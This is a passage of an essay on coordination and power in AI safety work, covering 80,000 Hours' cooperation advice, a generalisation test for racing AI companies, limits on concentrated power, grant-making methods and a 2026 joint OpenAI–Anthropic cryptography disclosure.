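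Much of 80,000 Hours' advice is to be unusually honest, helpful and willing to compromise, because trust lets community members share information and divide up the work. In one example, you value option A at 10 units and option B at 11, while others in the community value A at 30 and B at 10. The advice would often be to choose A, because you lose 1 unit by your own estimate and the others gain 20 by theirs. When an act is risky, 80,000 Hours suggests following the median opinion, which guards against the unilateralist's curse.

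Free-riders can exploit cooperation. For example, a company could help draft a standard, advertise its involvement and then ignore the expensive parts. 80,000 Hours suggests forgiving a first offence. If people keep taking without giving, it suggests withholding help from them, perhaps for one month, then two, then four. This works only if others can see the offence and the offender needs their help, and a leading AI company may need little of it.

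The approach is also slow, and people in a hurry fall back on what they can do alone. Nobody can work out the ideal job for thousands of people, and 80,000 Hours admits that the steps are often difficult and that many worthwhile swaps won't happen.

There is a less obvious problem with whose community it is. 80,000 Hours describes a group's ability to have an impact in the future with a rough formula:

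Community capital = sum of members' career capital × ability to coordinate

By 80,000 Hours' formula for community capital, a group can gain as much from trusting each other 10% more as from recruiting 10% more members with the same career capital (skills, connections and credentials). But 80,000 Hours also counts actions that "grow the influence of the community" among the ways to build community capital. Members who follow this advice may become more generous to one another while the group becomes more power-seeking in Ngo's sense. 80,000 Hours also recommends cooperating with outsiders, but to a lesser degree, so the best joint plan for AI safety advocates may still be one that other people would reject.

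### If everyone as confident did the same

Donors who think about one another's behaviour can end up playing what 80,000 Hours calls "donor of last resort". Each waits, hoping that someone else will fill a charity's funding gap, because they can still give later if nobody does. When everyone waits, the charity's leaders spend months raising money. 80,000 Hours suggests that each donor could cover a share of the gap in proportion to their total giving, or immediately fund anything above an agreed standard of quality. It defends both policies with a generalisation test, arguing that gaps fill quickly if everyone follows them.

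The test is more revealing for founders of AI companies, because many of them are confident. Suppose every new careful company joins the race on the same terms as before. Each company has an equal chance of winning, and each newcomer adds 4 points of risk by making the others hurry.

| Careful companies racing Google | Average risk before the hurry | Added by the hurry | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
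| 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 4 points | 19% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 8 points | 21.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12 points | 24.5% |

One careful company makes the world slightly safer, but three make it more dangerous than if none had started. An ordinary counterfactual estimate would show this to a founder who knew that another careful company already existed. The generalisation test reveals the problem when founders decide at the same time, or when each believes that they are the only careful one.

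If all three companies obey the test and stay out, they lose the 1 point that a single company would have gained. They can't recover it by chance, because if each independently went ahead with a probability of one in three, the average risk would be 20.02%, no better than if all three stayed out. They would have to talk and agree on which one goes ahead.

The essay *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes the hope for "One Winning AGI Project" as the theory of victory that produced OpenAI. Its author thinks this hope appeals to people who picture a world in which dangerous AI comes soon, improves suddenly and isn't aligned by default. If any of these conditions fails, the author expects more collaborative plans to look better and to fail more gracefully. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. The conditions may well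 be linked, so the true figure could be higher, but a planner who considers only that world ignores many others.

To apply the test, a planner has to know how many people share their confidence and what those people can do. The result can also change with how the planner describes the plan. If ten groups each publish their own safety standard, companies can pick the weakest, so "publish a standard" fails the test while "join the best existing standard" passes. Coalitions have the same problem. If every safety researcher took a company post, nobody would be left to check the companies from outside, and if everyone trained researchers, nobody would do any research.

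A planner could fix the last two cases by generalising a more flexible policy, such as "do whatever is most neglected". But they would then have to estimate what others will do again, so the test would add little. The test is most useful for plans in which only one group can succeed, since ten groups can't each gain sole control of the same project, however the policy is worded.

Another weakness of the test is that people without scruples won't apply it. If three careful founders stay out and a careless one goes ahead, the careful founders have only left the careless one with less competition. So a founder may fairly ask whether the relevant group is everyone with similar confidence or only those who would be persuaded by the test.

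### Limits on gaining power

Unlike the other rules, a limit on power removes options without ranking those that remain. It can also depend on facts that people can check now. For example, a planner who cannot predict the next ten years of AI can still find out whether a company's board can dismiss its chief executive.

Two checks, consent and accountability, address most of the dispute. Consent means that the people the power would affect, or representatives they chose, have agreed to it and were free to refuse. Accountability means that someone else can see how the holder uses the power and can take it away. An employer who offers a researcher a senior post consents only on the company's behalf, so such jobs have to be judged mainly on accountability. A founder who keeps permanent control of a company fails the accountability check, no matter how many investors have agreed.

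William MacAskill gave the case for and against such a limit in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026. The case against a limit is that one powerful actor may seem safer when many groups could each cause a catastrophe, which resembles Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act. MacAskill called this "not an insane view" but rejected it. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would keep some of them even after reflection. Those who reach the top of authoritarian states are far from a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao show. People with total power have no equals to argue with, so they are less likely to notice their mistakes.

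MacAskill and his colleagues have sketched an international project, led mainly by democracies, to build advanced AI. MacAskill argued that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian in this period, but that five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance, a number made up for illustration, there would be about a 6% chance that at least three of the five turn authoritarian and a 0.03% chance that all five do. A shared cause, such as AI that makes coups easier everywhere, would raise both figures.

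Wiblin raised the objection that the project would have to shut down its competitors, which some readers had found dystopian. MacAskill agreed that there was a "huge tension". He defended the proposal mainly by comparing it with what he thought would probably happen otherwise, a project run by the United States alone. This is again a replacement argument, so it depends on what the alternative would be. If the likely alternative were several projects under strong regulation, the same proposal would concentrate power.

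Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a real attempt to set limits on a powerful technology, and its critics have focused on who enforces them. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, objects that the document treats safety as a set of instructions to the model and gives users no assurances or way to complain. The Board adds that the document barely covers how anyone will hold Anthropic itself to account. The framers of the US Constitution separated powers because they expected even a well-meaning government to overreach.

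Instructions to an AI can restrain what it does for other people, but they can't by themselves restrain the company that writes them. If Anthropic can change the text alone, a clause against concentrating power binds Anthropic only as long as its leaders want it to. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi raises the question of how, and by whom, the document can be amended, but thinks it is much too early to make amendments difficult, since this is at best a second draft. That is a good reason to keep corrections easy, but a weaker reason to let one company remove the limits on itself. Anthropic could keep most of the text flexible while asking an outside body to approve changes to those limits.

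The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, whom Belshaw quotes, argues that private efforts of this kind make companies more transparent but don't create "genuine democratic legitimacy". MacAskill's proposal suggests one way to do better. If several countries wrote an AI's constitution together, each would distrust the others enough to want a clause that stopped the AI from helping another country's leader seize power. The limit then wouldn't depend on one author's good intentions.

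A consent requirement can also be too strict. If a treaty could bind only the companies that agreed to it, the most reckless company could exempt itself from the rules it most needed. A coalition can avoid this by seeking consent from governments, as the public's representatives, instead of from each company. Some governments may be reckless too, and an agreement without them will be weaker.

An overly strict limit leaves power to less scrupulous people. If two careful and two careless candidates have equal chances of getting a post, the chance of a careless appointment rises from 50% to 100% when the careful two withdraw. This is a reason to judge a post by its accountability rather than its influence, but a poor reason to accept unaccountable power, because every candidate can claim to be careful.

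### Paying for shared work

The mixed rule requires more information than any of its parts. It also fails if people don't apply the limits first, because someone who wants an excluded job can estimate an enormous counterfactual impact and then argue that it should override the limit.

The rule's last step, sharing the credit, is a practical problem for funders. 80,000 Hours imagines that GiveWell publishes research and another charity promotes it, raising $10 that neither could have raised alone. Each truthfully claims a counterfactual impact of $10 and persuades donors to cover $6 of costs, so donors spend $12 in total to raise $10. 80,000 Hours advises funders to treat the two groups as one when deciding whether the work is worth funding. It hasn't found a satisfactory way to divide the money between them, so it instead judges how significant each contribution was.

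The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a more formal method. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, and revised their estimates as they talked. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, likewise set values for deferring to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could make final adjustments. The round recommended $34.33 million in grants.

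Several grants went to indirect safety work, including $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, $328,000 for AI Standards Lab and its partner, and $289,000 for MATS, which trains researchers. A method based on marginal value can therefore support such work. The standards grant also shows why it helps to have evaluators with different priorities. The main panel and a simulated evaluator that averaged all twelve opinions both recommended giving it nothing. All of its funding came from two smaller panels, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom.

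Evaluators who estimate each applicant's impact separately can miss the value of combinations. A standard and training for the people who check that companies follow it may each be useless without the other. Both applications could look weak unless the evaluators notice this in discussion.

Tallinn has also tried to make the groups less dependent on one donor. Nearly $10 million of the recommended money was in matching pledges, which a group receives only if it raises money elsewhere. Tallinn gives up some influence when this works, as a sole funder does by recruiting a backup. *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* confirms that the pledges will continue, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

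But the pledges can mislead evaluators, because applicants who accept them get a higher score for the outside money they are expected to attract. Suppose a pledge draws in $100,000 from a donor who would otherwise have given it to a group that does 80% as much good with it. The pledge then adds only as much value as $20,000 of new money.

Retroactive funders avoid forecasts by paying for work after it has succeeded. Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, adopted the idea because people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) reports that Optimism has distributed more than 60 million of its tokens this way and that several other networks have copied the approach. Retroactive funding could suit indirect safety work, since a funder could wait to see which training programme or standard mattered.

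Retroactive funding has a mixed record so far. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* noted that many recipients were surprised by their rewards, which means the rewards were not yet an incentive to do the work. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* admits that the organisers struggled in both 2023 and 2024 to measure the scheme's success. Owocki, who writes for the funding platform Gitcoin and favours the method, lists other unsolved problems, including a bias toward established projects and the need for money before the work is finished. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* points out that using experts to judge the results also concentrates power in people who lack a democratic mandate.

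AI safety would add two difficulties. It is hard to identify a catastrophe that a good standard prevented, and a funder who pays for successes but doesn't charge for failures will encourage gambles. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. On average it does 5 units of harm, but its founders can expect to be paid for an average of 5 units of good.

### The cryptography statement as a test

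On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a joint decision to disclose weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but to withhold their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, researchers at the two companies separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which can also withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

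Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies had run safety tests on each other's models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described an open letter in which they and more than 100 other companies called for "collective action" to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks.

Counterfactual impact and the best joint plan both favour keeping the methods secret, provided both companies do so. If either published, the other's silence would protect nobody, so each company's counterfactual impact is the whole benefit as long as the other also stays silent. Speaking together was also useful. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that seemingly conflicting warnings over the previous week had confused even security experts, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies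 plunged.

The companies also used a replacement argument, pointing out that American laboratories aren't the only ones and endorsing the view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two independent discoveries are better evidence for this than Altman had in 2015, when he guessed that nobody could stop AI. But they show only that each company could be replaced by the other. As with the early chatbots, two leading laboratories can each cite the other as the "someone else" who would do the work anyway, while outsiders are still a long way behind.

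Secrecy protects organisations only until an outsider repeats the discovery, so the length of the companies' lead matters a great deal. If an outsider will repeat it in one year and most organisations need three years to replace the weak algorithms, those organisations will be exposed for two years. If everyone moved as fast as the two companies plan to, nobody would be exposed. Most of the benefit therefore depends on thousands of other organisations, which the companies can warn but can't force to act.

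Telling one's own government first does less well on the generalisation test. If every AI developer did this, Chinese developers would tell Beijing, and each government could exploit the weaknesses it heard about before others had repaired them. The US National Security Agency, which called for the faster move to new standards, also collects foreign intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described cooperation with the companies as essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". It would be better if every developer warned the maintainers of the affected systems in all countries at the same time, though telling more people would make a leak more likely.

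Secrecy also weakens accountability. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can very easily check an attack like the one on HAWK, because the researchers can hand over code that recovers the secret keys. The December statement gives outsiders no comparable code to run. People whose bank records and messages depend on the weak algorithms have to trust the companies' and the government's assurance that there is no immediate threat.

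A planner using the mixed rule could still support withholding the methods, since publishing them now might hurt millions of people who never agreed to the risk. But the limit on power would require some outside check. The companies could show the work confidentially to independent cryptographers from several countries and let them report whether the public description is accurate. Those cryptographers could also judge how much credit each company deserves for its restraint, which nobody else could reward. The companies could also set a date for publishing the methods, and extend it briefly only if the reviewers agreed, so that temporary secrecy didn't become a permanent advantage.
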